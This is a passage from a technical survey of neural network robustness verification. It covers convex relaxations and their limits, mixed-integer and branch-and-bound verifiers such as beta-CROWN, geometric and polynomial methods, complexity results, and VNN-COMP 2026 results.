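The bound is exact if and only if some optimal matrix has rank one, since such a matrix contains the products from a single real run of the network. A matrix of higher rank can describe an average of several fictitious runs, which may individually violate the quadratic constraints as long as their average satisfies them.

The two-unit example has an optimal matrix of this kind, the average of two equally weighted cases with inputs (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε). The outputs are about (1.71ε, 0.71ε) in the first case and (0.71ε, 1.71ε) in the second. The first unit's input is 2ε in the first case and 0 in the second, so neither of its outputs is correct. But its a² and az both average about 1.71ε², which satisfies the relaxed constraint, and the same holds for the second unit. The outputs add up to (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε in both cases. The semidefinite bound on the margin is therefore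 about 1.5 − 2.41ε, which certifies radii below about 0.62, better than the triangles' 0.5 but short of 0.75.

Semidefinite programs are not always tighter than linear ones. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can be tighter when a layer has only one unit, because there are no dependencies between units to exploit. They also note that the semidefinite method works only for ReLU activations, while their own method covers many others. Semidefinite programs also require a lot of computation, which makes them hard to use on large networks.

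### Multipliers that are functions

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) generalises Lagrange multipliers to give a framework that includes both linear and semidefinite bounds. It replaces the ordinary multiplier, a fixed weight on a constraint, with a functional multiplier, which can be any function of the values in a layer.

For a network with one hidden layer, let z(x) be the values that enter the ReLUs, and let m(z) be the margin as a function of those values. For any function λ, we can subtract λ(z) from the margin and add it back. Minimising the two parts separately then gives a lower bound:

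m(z(x)) ≥ min over z in the box [m(z) − λ(z)] + min over x in the ball λ(z(x)).

In the example, m(z) = 1.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). The table gives the bounds for three choices of λ, with t = 1/(4√2·ε) in the quadratic one.

| Function λ(z) | First minimum | Second minimum | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(z₁ + z₂)/2 | 1.5 − 2ε | −ε | 0.5 |
| −(z₁ + z₂)/2 − t(z₁² + z₂²) | 1.5 − 0.71ε | −1.71ε | 0.62 |
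| −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) | 1.5 | −2ε | 0.75 |

The linear function gives the same bound as the triangles, and the quadratic function gives the same bound as the semidefinite program. Berrada and colleagues prove that both pairs of bounds agree in general, using a particular grouping of the layers in the semidefinite case. The quadratic term helps because z₁² + z₂² is at most 4ε² on the diamond but reaches 8ε² at the corners of the box.

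They also prove that every choice of functions gives a valid bound, and that the bound is exact when the function at each layer equals what the rest of the network computes from that layer. In the table's last row, λ is the margin without its constant. But the second minimum then amounts to the original attack problem, which is NP-hard in general. A useful function must therefore closely approximate the rest of the network yet be easy to minimise.

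Berrada and colleagues designed the framework for networks with random weights or random inputs, where the multipliers apply to probability distributions. Even linear functions helped. For an MNIST network with 512 hidden units and random weights, they certified 74.6% of 500 test images at a max-norm radius of 0.025, compared with 60.2% for bound propagation. The improvement added more than 500 seconds to a running time of 16 seconds. They caution that the results, as with all the other methods, depend heavily on the limits for the hidden units.

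### Functions that a relaxation cannot bound exactly

Many different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact for one and loose for another. But even some very simple functions have no network that the fastest relaxations can bound exactly, so training with these relaxations cannot always avoid looseness by finding a different network for the same function.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, show that for any ReLU network that classifies three points on a line, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval propagation cannot prove. They show a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points at 2, 4, 6 and so on have alternating labels, and we want to prove that the label is constant within distance α of each point, where α is at most 1. If there are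 at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, interval propagation cannot prove this for any network with one hidden layer. For α = 0.5, it fails with nine or more points.

Networks with one hidden layer can still classify all these points robustly, so the failure lies in the proof method. Each time the label changes, the network's output must reverse direction, which requires adding units with slopes of opposite sign. The slopes cancel in the output, but interval propagation adds their absolute values. The error grows along the row of points and exceeds the margin near one end.

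These results are compatible with an earlier theorem that seems to contradict them. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) recounts the theorem: for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval limits that are correct to within the tolerance. The three-point result leaves no room for a tolerance because it requires proofs on regions that touch. The stronger result allows space between the regions but applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

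Baader and colleagues study which continuous piecewise linear functions each relaxation can bound exactly on every box, if we can choose the network. The table combines their results with a later one for joint relaxations of whole layers, explained below.

| Relaxation | Functions of one input | Functions of two or more inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | All monotone functions, but not all convex ones | Not even all functions that are both monotone and convex |
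| Triangles | All monotone functions and all convex ones | Not even all functions that are both monotone and convex |
| Best joint relaxation of each layer | All | All |

The counterexample for the triangle relaxation is max(x, y), the larger of two numbers. The simplest network for it computes y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the relaxation allows ReLU(x − y) to reach (x − y + 1)/2. The resulting upper bound is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. The failure is striking because the function never decreases as x or y increases, so evaluating it at (1, 1) gives the exact upper bound.

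Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network does better. Close enough to a suitable point on the line x = y, every unit is either stable or switches exactly on that line. They show that a single ReLU plus a linear function can replace the network in this neighbourhood without loosening the triangle bounds. That replacement must be y + ReLU(x − y), up to a shift and a change of scale, and its triangle bound is too large.

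The proof applies only to relaxations that are no tighter than the triangle. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' inequalities for the same unit include ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding y to both sides gives max(x, y) ≤ 1, the exact bound. The triangle relaxation is looser, again because it reduces the unit's inputs to the single number x − y.

### The limits of joint relaxations

The strongest relaxation that treats one layer at a time computes the exact convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs, using all the units at once. This takes too much computation for a large network, and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even this relaxation is not always exact.

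They give a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), together with two thin arms along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The smallest output on this set is 1. The point (1, 1) lies halfway between the ends of the arms, so every convex set that contains the pairs also contains (1, 1), where the output is 0. Constraints on later layers cannot remove the point, because each of them involves only neighbouring layers. The best bound is therefore at most 0. Multiplying the output by a large number makes the error as large as we like.

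Constraints that span several layers can remove such a point, and a relaxation that spans the whole network is exact. Mao and colleagues show that spanning any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% is not enough in general. They separate the two parts of the example with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. The function stays the same, but no constraint spanning that fraction of the layers reaches from one part to the other. They prove similar results for sigmoid and tanh networks, and have checked all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

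This barrier concerns particular networks, while the result for triangles holds for every network that computes max(x, y). Mao and colleagues prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their general construction is impractical because it adds units that clip the output to its exact range, and finding that range is the original problem. For the maximum of several numbers between 0 and 1, a much weaker relaxation is already exact on a suitable network. It handles one ReLU output at a time, together with all the inputs to its layer, and the proof applies the max(x, y) argument repeatedly.

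Jointly relaxing only the unstable units would not tighten the bound here. The network for max(x, y) has a single unstable unit, so the joint relaxation is just the triangle, and its bound is again 1.5. The exact bound also uses the value of y, which a stable unit carries through the layer.

A joint relaxation loses nothing when the set of possible first-layer outputs is already convex. In the example with the two arms, the relaxation is loose because the first layer turns a square of inputs into a set that is not convex. In the two-unit network, the possible outputs are all the pairs with a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2ε. This set is convex, so taking its hull adds nothing and the bound is exact, even though both units are unstable.

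Mao and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact for any ReLU network once we divide the ball into convex pieces that every layer maps to convex sets. A method that relaxes one unit at a time generally has to keep dividing until every unit is stable. For the two-unit network, that takes four pieces, while the joint relaxation needs only one. In the worst case over all orders of splitting, the joint relaxation never needs more pieces, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer. But it takes much more computation per piece.

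## Exact methods that make the two bounds meet

A ReLU network is linear wherever no unit switches on or off, so every relaxation described so far becomes exact once we divide the ball finely enough. Exact methods use this to compute the smallest margin in the ball or the robustness radius. They have to account for every combination of on and off units, and their speed depends on how many combinations they can rule out without examining them.

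### A switch for every unstable unit

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable unit a variable s that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output a satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l(1 − s), with s = 0 or s = 1.

If s = 0, the lower and upper bounds on the output are both 0, so a = 0, and a ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. If s = 1, both bounds are z, so a = z, and a ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. These are the two cases of the ReLU. Stable units need no switch, and everything else in the attack problem is linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist.

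Letting s take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation again. In the two-unit example at radius 0.7, the relaxed problem has a solution at the input (0.7, 0) with both switches at 0.75 and both outputs at 1.05, and the margin there is −0.6. A real unit is either on or off, and requiring each switch to be 0 or 1 raises the minimum margin to its true value, 0.1.

The program can also minimise the distance from the nominal input, subject to another label having the highest score. Its solution is then the nearest adversarial example, and the minimum distance is the robustness radius. The program stays linear for the ℓ1 and max norms, but the ℓ2 norm makes the objective quadratic.

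This work produced MIPVerify, the solver Marro and Lombardi used to measure the error of attacks. Tjeng and colleagues used MIPVerify to compute the exact robust error of several MNIST classifiers over the whole test set. The table shows four networks with the same architecture, each trained with Wong and Kolter's bound for the radius in its row.

| Max-norm radius | PGD, at least | Exact | Earlier certificate, at most |
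|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

We can use the exact value to measure how much each of the two causes contributes to the gap. At radius 0.4, PGD missed adversarial examples for 9.8% of the images, and the certificate failed to certify another 13.5% that are robust. The solver took between 3.5 and 7.3 seconds per image on average.

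The number of unstable units affects running time far more than network size does. Of two networks with 4,804 units each, the one trained with Wong and Kolter's bound had about 121 unstable units per image at radius 0.1 and took 3.5 seconds, while the one trained on PGD examples had about 546 and took 136 seconds. For a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, verification reached the 20-minute time limit on only 0.31% of images. An MNIST network with 500 units, about 298 of them unstable, was much harder to verify, and its robust error is known only to lie between 14.36% and 30.81%.

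Good limits l and u are therefore worth some effort. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for units that still look unstable. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average time on one network rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

### Branch and bound

General-purpose solvers handle the switches by branch and bound, and most specialised verifiers now use their own version of it. The method keeps a lower bound on the smallest margin from a relaxation and an upper bound from attacks:

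1. Bound the smallest margin in the ball from below, and look for an input with a negative margin.
2. If the lower bound is positive, report that the ball is robust. If the attack succeeds, report that it is not.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and create two subproblems, one where the unit is on and one where it is off.
4. Bound each subproblem, drop those with a positive lower bound, and return to step 3 with the rest.

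The lower bound for the ball is the lowest bound among the subproblems, and the upper bound is the smallest margin at any input evaluated so far. The search can stop before the two bounds are equal, because the sign of the smallest margin in the ball determines whether the ball is robust.

For the two-unit network at radius 0.7, the search goes as follows.

| First unit | Second unit | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
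|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | Not split | −0.6 | Split the first unit |
| Off | Not split | 0.1 | Proved |
| On | Not split | −0.6 | Split the second unit |
| On | Off | 0.1 | Proved |
| On | On | 0.1 | Proved |

When the first unit is off, only the second unit's output remains, and it is at most 1.4. When the first unit is on, its output is exactly x₁ + x₂, but the bound doesn't improve, because at the corner (0.7, 0.7) the first output is 1.4 and the triangle relaxation still allows the second output to be 0.7 when its true value is 0. Splitting the second unit removes this error. The three proved cases cover the whole ball, so the classifier is robust on it. An attack at (0.7, 0) finds a margin of 0.1, which equals the lower bound, so the smallest margin is exactly 0.1.

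At radius 0.8 the search needs no splits, because the input (0.8, 0) is adversarial.

With k unstable units there are at most 2ᵏ final cases, and the margin is linear in each, so the search always ends. How soon it ends depends on which units it splits first. BaBSR, a common rule, estimates how much splitting each unit would improve the bound and picks the unit with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching takes a few of the best candidates from such a ranking, computes quick bounds for each and splits the one with the best result. On one CIFAR-10 network, *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports about 510,000 branches per problem with BaBSR and 208,000 with filtered smart branching.

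A verifier can also split the input by cutting the ball into smaller boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that the relaxations tighten as the boxes shrink. In the example, if a small square of width w sits in the top right-hand corner of the ball of radius 0.7, the first unit is on throughout, the second is unstable, and the bound on the margin is 0.1 − w/2. The square must be narrower than 0.2 to be verified, although one split on the second unit would settle the same corner. Splitting the input works well when there are only a few inputs, as in many control problems, but for an MNIST image, halving the range of every pixel once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

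### Split constraints as extra multipliers

Each split adds a constraint such as z ≥ 0. Linear programs can include such constraints directly but are slow to solve. CROWN's backward pass is fast but cannot enforce them. It can replace the split unit's ReLU with z or 0, but it still minimises over the whole ball, including inputs that violate the constraint.

Wang and colleagues solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. When the backward pass reaches a unit switched on by a split, it subtracts β·z from the current expression. This cannot raise the expression for any input with z ≥ 0, so the result is still a lower bound. For a unit switched off, the pass adds β·z instead. As with the earlier multipliers, every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, and they use gradient ascent to find a good one.

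Suppose both units of the example are on. The rival score is then 2x₁, and we want a lower limit for it. An ordinary backward pass at radius 0.7 gives −1.4, because x₁ can be as low as −0.7 in the ball. But the splits require x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Setting both β values to 1 subtracts (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ from the score, which raises the lower limit to 0, the exact value.

The multipliers also reveal cases that no input can reach. The three-unit network from earlier sections has a third unit with input a₁ + a₂ − 1. If the first two units are off, this input is −1, so the third unit can't be on. In the subproblem that assumes the first two are off and the third is on, the bound is 1.5 + β, which grows without limit as β increases. This growth shows that the constraints contradict each other, so the verifier can drop the subproblem. Without this test, branch and bound with CROWN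 would not be complete, because it could reach a final case that contains no inputs and still fail to prove it.

For fixed limits on the hidden units, the best values of α and β give the same bound as the linear program with the split constraints. Wang and colleagues can get a tighter bound than that program by optimising the limits together with α and β.

The main advantage of β-CROWN is speed. On 100 problems for the CIFAR-10 network above, an older verifier based on linear programs averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 branches, and 36% of the problems exceeded the one-hour limit. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and 208,000 branches, and 3% timed out. The two ran on different hardware, but the gap is still large. The older method spent over two seconds on each branch, and β-CROWN spent less than a thousandth of a second. Bounding many small subproblems quickly was more useful than bounding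 a few slowly.

### What cutting planes and clipping add

Each branch that the search proves narrows down where a counterexample can be. In the example, proving the case where the first unit is off shows that any counterexample must have s₁ = 1. By symmetry, s₂ must also be 1. Adding both conditions to the original problem makes both units linear, and the bound rises from −0.6 to 0.1. In a larger network, a proved branch usually involves several units. If no counterexample has units 1 and 2 both on, then every counterexample satisfies s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1, and the verifier can use this inequality in all the other branches.

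Such an inequality is called a cutting plane. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that the BICCOS method derives cutting planes from the search tree, and that these tighten the bound at the root and reduce the depth of the search. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN uses BICCOS together with β-CROWN, and that for smaller networks it can also pass the mixed-integer program to a commercial solver.

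A remaining weakness is that most verifiers compute the limits on the hidden units only once, for the whole ball, because repeating the full calculation in every branch would take too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens these limits with little extra computation by using linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed.

One source of inequalities is the bound on the margin. At radius 0.7, the backward pass on the two-unit network gives m(x) ≥ 0.1 − x₁. This is too weak to prove the whole ball, but it does prove every input with x₁ < 0.1. Only the inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.1 still need checking, so we can clip the rest away and recompute the limits on the smaller box. Repeating this three times proves the whole ball without any splits:

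| x₁ still to check | Limits on both ReLU inputs | Lower bound on the margin | Newly proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 to 0.7 | −1.4 to 1.4 | −0.60 | x₁ < 0.10 |
| 0.10 to 0.7 | −0.60 to 1.4 | −0.32 | x₁ < 0.47 |
| 0.47 to 0.7 | −0.23 to 1.4 | −0.10 | x₁ < 0.64 |
| 0.64 to 0.7 | −0.06 to 1.4 | 0.05 | Everything left |

Larger problems still need branching, and Zhou and colleagues clip after each split. The splits add further inequalities. If a branch requires z ≥ 0 and the verifier has bounded z above by a linear function of the input, that function must also be at least 0 on that branch.

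Relaxed clipping uses the inequalities to shrink the input box to the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs, for which there is a formula, and then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds on the new box. On one network this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing the bounds in full. Complete clipping instead minimises each hidden unit's linear bound subject to an inequality. The dual of that problem has a single multiplier and a concave, piecewise linear objective, so its exact maximum can be found by sorting the points where the slope changes.

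Complete clipping removes more subproblems but does more work on each. On the competition benchmark lsnc, it cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On the benchmark nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, whereas relaxed clipping lowered the time to 1,194 seconds.

The next table compares the bounds for one set of networks across these developments. It gives the percentage of test images certified as robust at a max-norm radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, and the upper bound that attacks place on the percentage that are robust.

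| Network | CROWN | Müller and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues, with cutting planes | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5% | 37.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 51.5% | 65.0% |

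For the MNIST network, the two bounds have almost met. Most of the progress on these networks since 2021 came from cutting planes, and adding clipping to BICCOS raised the certified share by at most one percentage point. Clipping helped more on a larger benchmark built on CIFAR-100, where it raised the number of verified cases from 121 to 131. At most 168 cases in that benchmark can be verified, because attacks succeed on the rest, so 37 remain undecided.

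### Searching outward from the nominal input

Branch and bound starts with a ball of fixed radius. A geometric search starts at the nominal input and moves outward until it reaches the decision boundary, so it finds the radius directly. It relies on the fact that the linear pieces of a ReLU network are convex polytopes that fit together along whole faces. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, prove this and use it in an algorithm called GeoCert:

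1. Find the linear piece that contains the nominal input, and put each of its faces in a queue ordered by distance from that input.
2. Take the nearest face from the queue.
3. If the face lies on the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the robustness radius.
4. Otherwise, cross the face into the next piece, add that piece's faces to the queue, and return to step 2.

The distance to the face taken in step 2 is always a valid certified radius, because the search has already covered everything closer. A user can therefore stop early and keep that radius.

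In the two-unit network, the centre touches all four pieces at once, so a nominal input at (−0.4, 0) shows the process better. Both units are off there. The nearest faces, at max-norm distance 0.2, are the lines where one of the units turns on, and they lead to the two pieces where exactly one unit is on. The next faces, at distance 0.4, lead to the piece where both are on. The nearest face on the decision boundary belongs to one of the slanted sides, and its distance of 0.95 is the radius for this input. The vertical side of the robust region is farther away, at 1.15.

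GeoCert can skip some pieces by using a Lipschitz constant L for the margin. It then orders the faces by the distance from the input to a point on the face plus the margin at that point divided by L, because the boundary must be at least that second amount farther away. The search also starts with the Lipschitz certificate as its lower bound. For the input (−0.4, 0), the bound starts at 1.5/2 = 0.75 and rises to 0.95.

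Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. It found the same exact distances as the mixed-integer solver but took longer. For a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, GeoCert took an average of 21.9 seconds to compute the ℓ2 distance, compared with 5.8 seconds for the solver. On a slightly deeper network, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had the larger lower bound in every case examined. The nearest adversarial examples GeoCert found were on average 31.6% closer than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

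Computing the distance to each face takes much of the time because it requires a linear or quadratic program. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, instead compute the distance to the plane that contains the face, which needs only a simple formula. The plane is never farther away than the face, so the search can't miss a piece, though it may visit some unnecessarily. In the example, the face at distance 0.4 lies on a line whose nearest point is 0.2 away.

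With this shortcut, the method can return "unknown". This happens when the plane of a decision boundary enters the ball, but the plane's nearest point lies outside the current piece and keeps the nominal label, so the method can't tell whether the boundary itself enters the ball. On 100 images for an MNIST network with three layers of 20 units, it returned "unknown" for four and timed out on one. Its median time was 0.012 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for GeoCert and 97 for the mixed-integer solver. On a network with nine layers of 20 units, it exceeded the two-minute limit for 37 of the 100 images. It handled much deeper networks when they were trained to be easy to verify, and one with 20 layers of 100 units had no timeouts.

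### Exact distances for polynomial networks

If a network uses powers such as z² instead of ReLU, its scores are polynomials and there are no linear pieces to search. The decision boundary against one rival is the set where a single polynomial, the margin, is zero. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, compute the exact ℓ2 distance to this set. At the nearest boundary point x, the line back to the nominal input x₀ must be perpendicular to the boundary, so

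x − x₀ + λ∇m(x) = 0 and m(x) = 0

for some number λ, where ∇m is the gradient of the margin. With n inputs, these are n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns.

The equations usually have several solutions, many of them complex numbers. To find them all, Alexandr and colleagues use homotopy continuation, which starts with a simpler system whose solutions are known and gradually changes it into the required one while tracking each solution. The distance to the nearest real solution is the radius for that rival.

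For the margin m(x) = 1 − x₁² − 4x₂² with the nominal input at the origin, the decision boundary is an ellipse. The distance from the origin to the boundary is stationary at four points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The robust radius is the smallest of these distances, 0.5. A local search that stopped at (1, 0) would give a radius of 1, which is twice the true value.

The number of complex solutions for a typical nominal input is called the Euclidean distance degree, and Alexandr and colleagues propose it as a measure of how hard a network is to verify. It is four for an ellipse but two for a circle, so it depends on the weights as well as the architecture. The general upper limit on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

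With more than two labels, the boundary between the nominal label and another label can include points where a third label has the highest score. Alexandr and colleagues prove that including these points doesn't change the final radius. At any such point, the nominal label must already have stopped having the highest score somewhere on the straight path from the nominal input, so a closer boundary point exists. Leaving out the conditions that exclude these points makes the system of equations much smaller when there are many labels.

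### Why exact verification is hard

Every exact method above can take exponential time on some networks, and complexity theory suggests that this is unavoidable. Deciding whether a ball contains an adversarial input is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because a positive answer has a short proof, which lists the units that are on and off. A linear program then checks whether some input in the ball produces that pattern and gets another label. Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that guessing the input itself, instead of the pattern, doesn't work without a limit on how many digits the input needs. Their later version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves a limit that an earlier argument had left out.

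The question is also as hard as any in NP. A construction in Wurm (2026), *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows why. It starts with a logical formula of m clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three statements is true, such as "A is true" or "B is false". Deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause is a standard NP-complete problem. Wurm builds a small ReLU network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. Rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to the nearest of the two never lowers the output, and the output is 0 when every input is ½.

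This becomes a robustness question if the network's output is the rival's score and the nominal label has the constant score m − ½. Every coordinate of the nominal input is ½, so the max-norm ball of radius ½ around it contains every assignment. The rival wins somewhere in the ball if and only if some assignment satisfies all m clauses, so a fast exact verifier would also solve the logical problem. Sälzer and Lange show that the general problem of deciding whether a network can produce a given kind of output is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

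Certifying that the ball contains no adversarial input is the complement of deciding whether it contains one, so it is coNP-complete. Papers often call robustness verification "NP-complete" without saying which of the two problems they mean. An adversarial example is a short proof that a network is not robust. If every robust ball also had a proof of polynomial length in the size of the network that could be checked in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

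The certificates described earlier are consistent with this. A single list of multipliers is short, but for some robust balls no single list proves robustness. Branch and bound always produces a proof eventually, with one list for each final case, but the number of cases can be exponential. The proof for the two-unit network at radius 0.7 has three cases. Proofs for trained networks can also be short. On the MNIST network with an exact robust error of 4.38%, Tjeng and colleagues found that the solver needed no branching for at least half of the images.

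Even approximating the radius is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, for all large networks with n units, that the true ℓ1 radius is at most 0.99 ln n times the radius it certifies. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9. Fast certificates may still come much closer on particular networks.

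These are worst-case results, but a result by Soltanalian, cited by Wurm, makes it less likely that they depend on carefully arranged weights. Even after small random noise has changed every weight, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. The original networks are still chosen to be difficult, so the result doesn't show that networks trained on ordinary data are hard to verify.

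Questions about all inputs at once may be harder still. Wurm considers the claim that no input in a domain is robust, meaning that for every input there is a perturbation of size at most ε that changes the label. Because the claim has this "for every, there exists" form, deciding it is no harder than problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that begins with NP and coNP. Wurm leaves open whether it is as hard as the hardest problems at that level. One robust input would disprove the claim, but checking that the input is robust is itself a coNP question. Proving the claim would require a perturbation for each of infinitely many inputs, so successful attacks on every image in a test set are evidence for it but do not prove it.

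## What current verifiers settle, and how rounding error makes answers conflict

Exact verification can take exponential time in the worst case, but we can infer little from this about how often verifiers finish on the networks people test. The yearly competition VNN-COMP measures this by running many tools on the same problems, on hardware of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues report the July 2026 results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

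A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Faster answers earn no extra points. The organisers group related instances into benchmarks and rescale the points on each one so that the best tool gets 100.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck's two developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It beat α,β-CROWN on the benchmark with planted counterexamples, where α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, while Vibecheck gave 53 correct answers and no wrong ones.

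Over the whole track, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers also ran a deliberately simple tool that tries PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so most of the counterexamples were easy to find, and the more elaborate methods helped mainly with proofs.

### Results for image classifiers

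Eight of the benchmarks concern the robustness of image classifiers. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on them.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA, fully connected networks | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
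| MetaRoom, small camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet, VGGNet-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,003 | 552 | 251 | 200 |

These shares depend heavily on how the designers chose the instances. For CIFAR-100, they left out images that plain CROWN can verify. For the vision transformers, they also left out images on which PGD succeeded. VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 instances allow only one pixel to change.

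Challenging Certified Training also ran α,β-CROWN on complete test sets, which better represent ordinary cases. It used six networks trained to be certifiably robust and allowed 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 cases, 5% remained undecided. The share was 14% for a wide CIFAR-10 network at a max-norm radius of 2/255.

In the competition, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the next best tool proved 123. If those proofs are correct, only 123 of the 1,003 image instances remain open. But ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

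The scoring cannot settle the matter, because a verifier loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. That is unlikely on a benchmark that excludes images PGD can attack, and the benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and reports "robust" if its search finds no violation. It gave 204 of these answers, which its developer describes as unsound, but had only two wrong answers of any kind.

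### A new rule for counterexamples

Checking a counterexample is simpler than checking a proof, but rounding causes problems for both. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by less than a fixed tolerance, which in effect enlarged the ball.

The two-unit network from earlier sections has a robustness radius of 0.75, so a proof that the ball of radius 0.74999 is robust is correct. The input (0.75, 0) has a margin of zero and lies 0.00001 outside that ball. If a tie counts as losing the label, this input would also have been accepted as a correct counterexample under a tolerance of 0.0001. In exact arithmetic, a certified radius can never exceed the distance to an adversarial input. The two answers here seem to conflict only because they are about different balls.

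In 2026 the organisers began to require that the input satisfy its constraints exactly. They run the network on it with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and every tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but has no effect on tools that reported a proof.
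- Otherwise, the answer is wrong.

A counterexample can therefore no longer come from outside the ball. But in the second case, a proof and a counterexample can still both earn points. The organisers accept this because two programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same valid counterexample.

They also acknowledge the deeper problem that the reference run itself uses rounded arithmetic, whereas many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Using a fixed software version makes the decision reproducible, but another implementation might give a borderline input a different label.

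### Test cases with known answers

Most competition instances have no answer known in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed. Troxell and colleagues address this with VeriStress-GT, a set of instances that are robust by construction.

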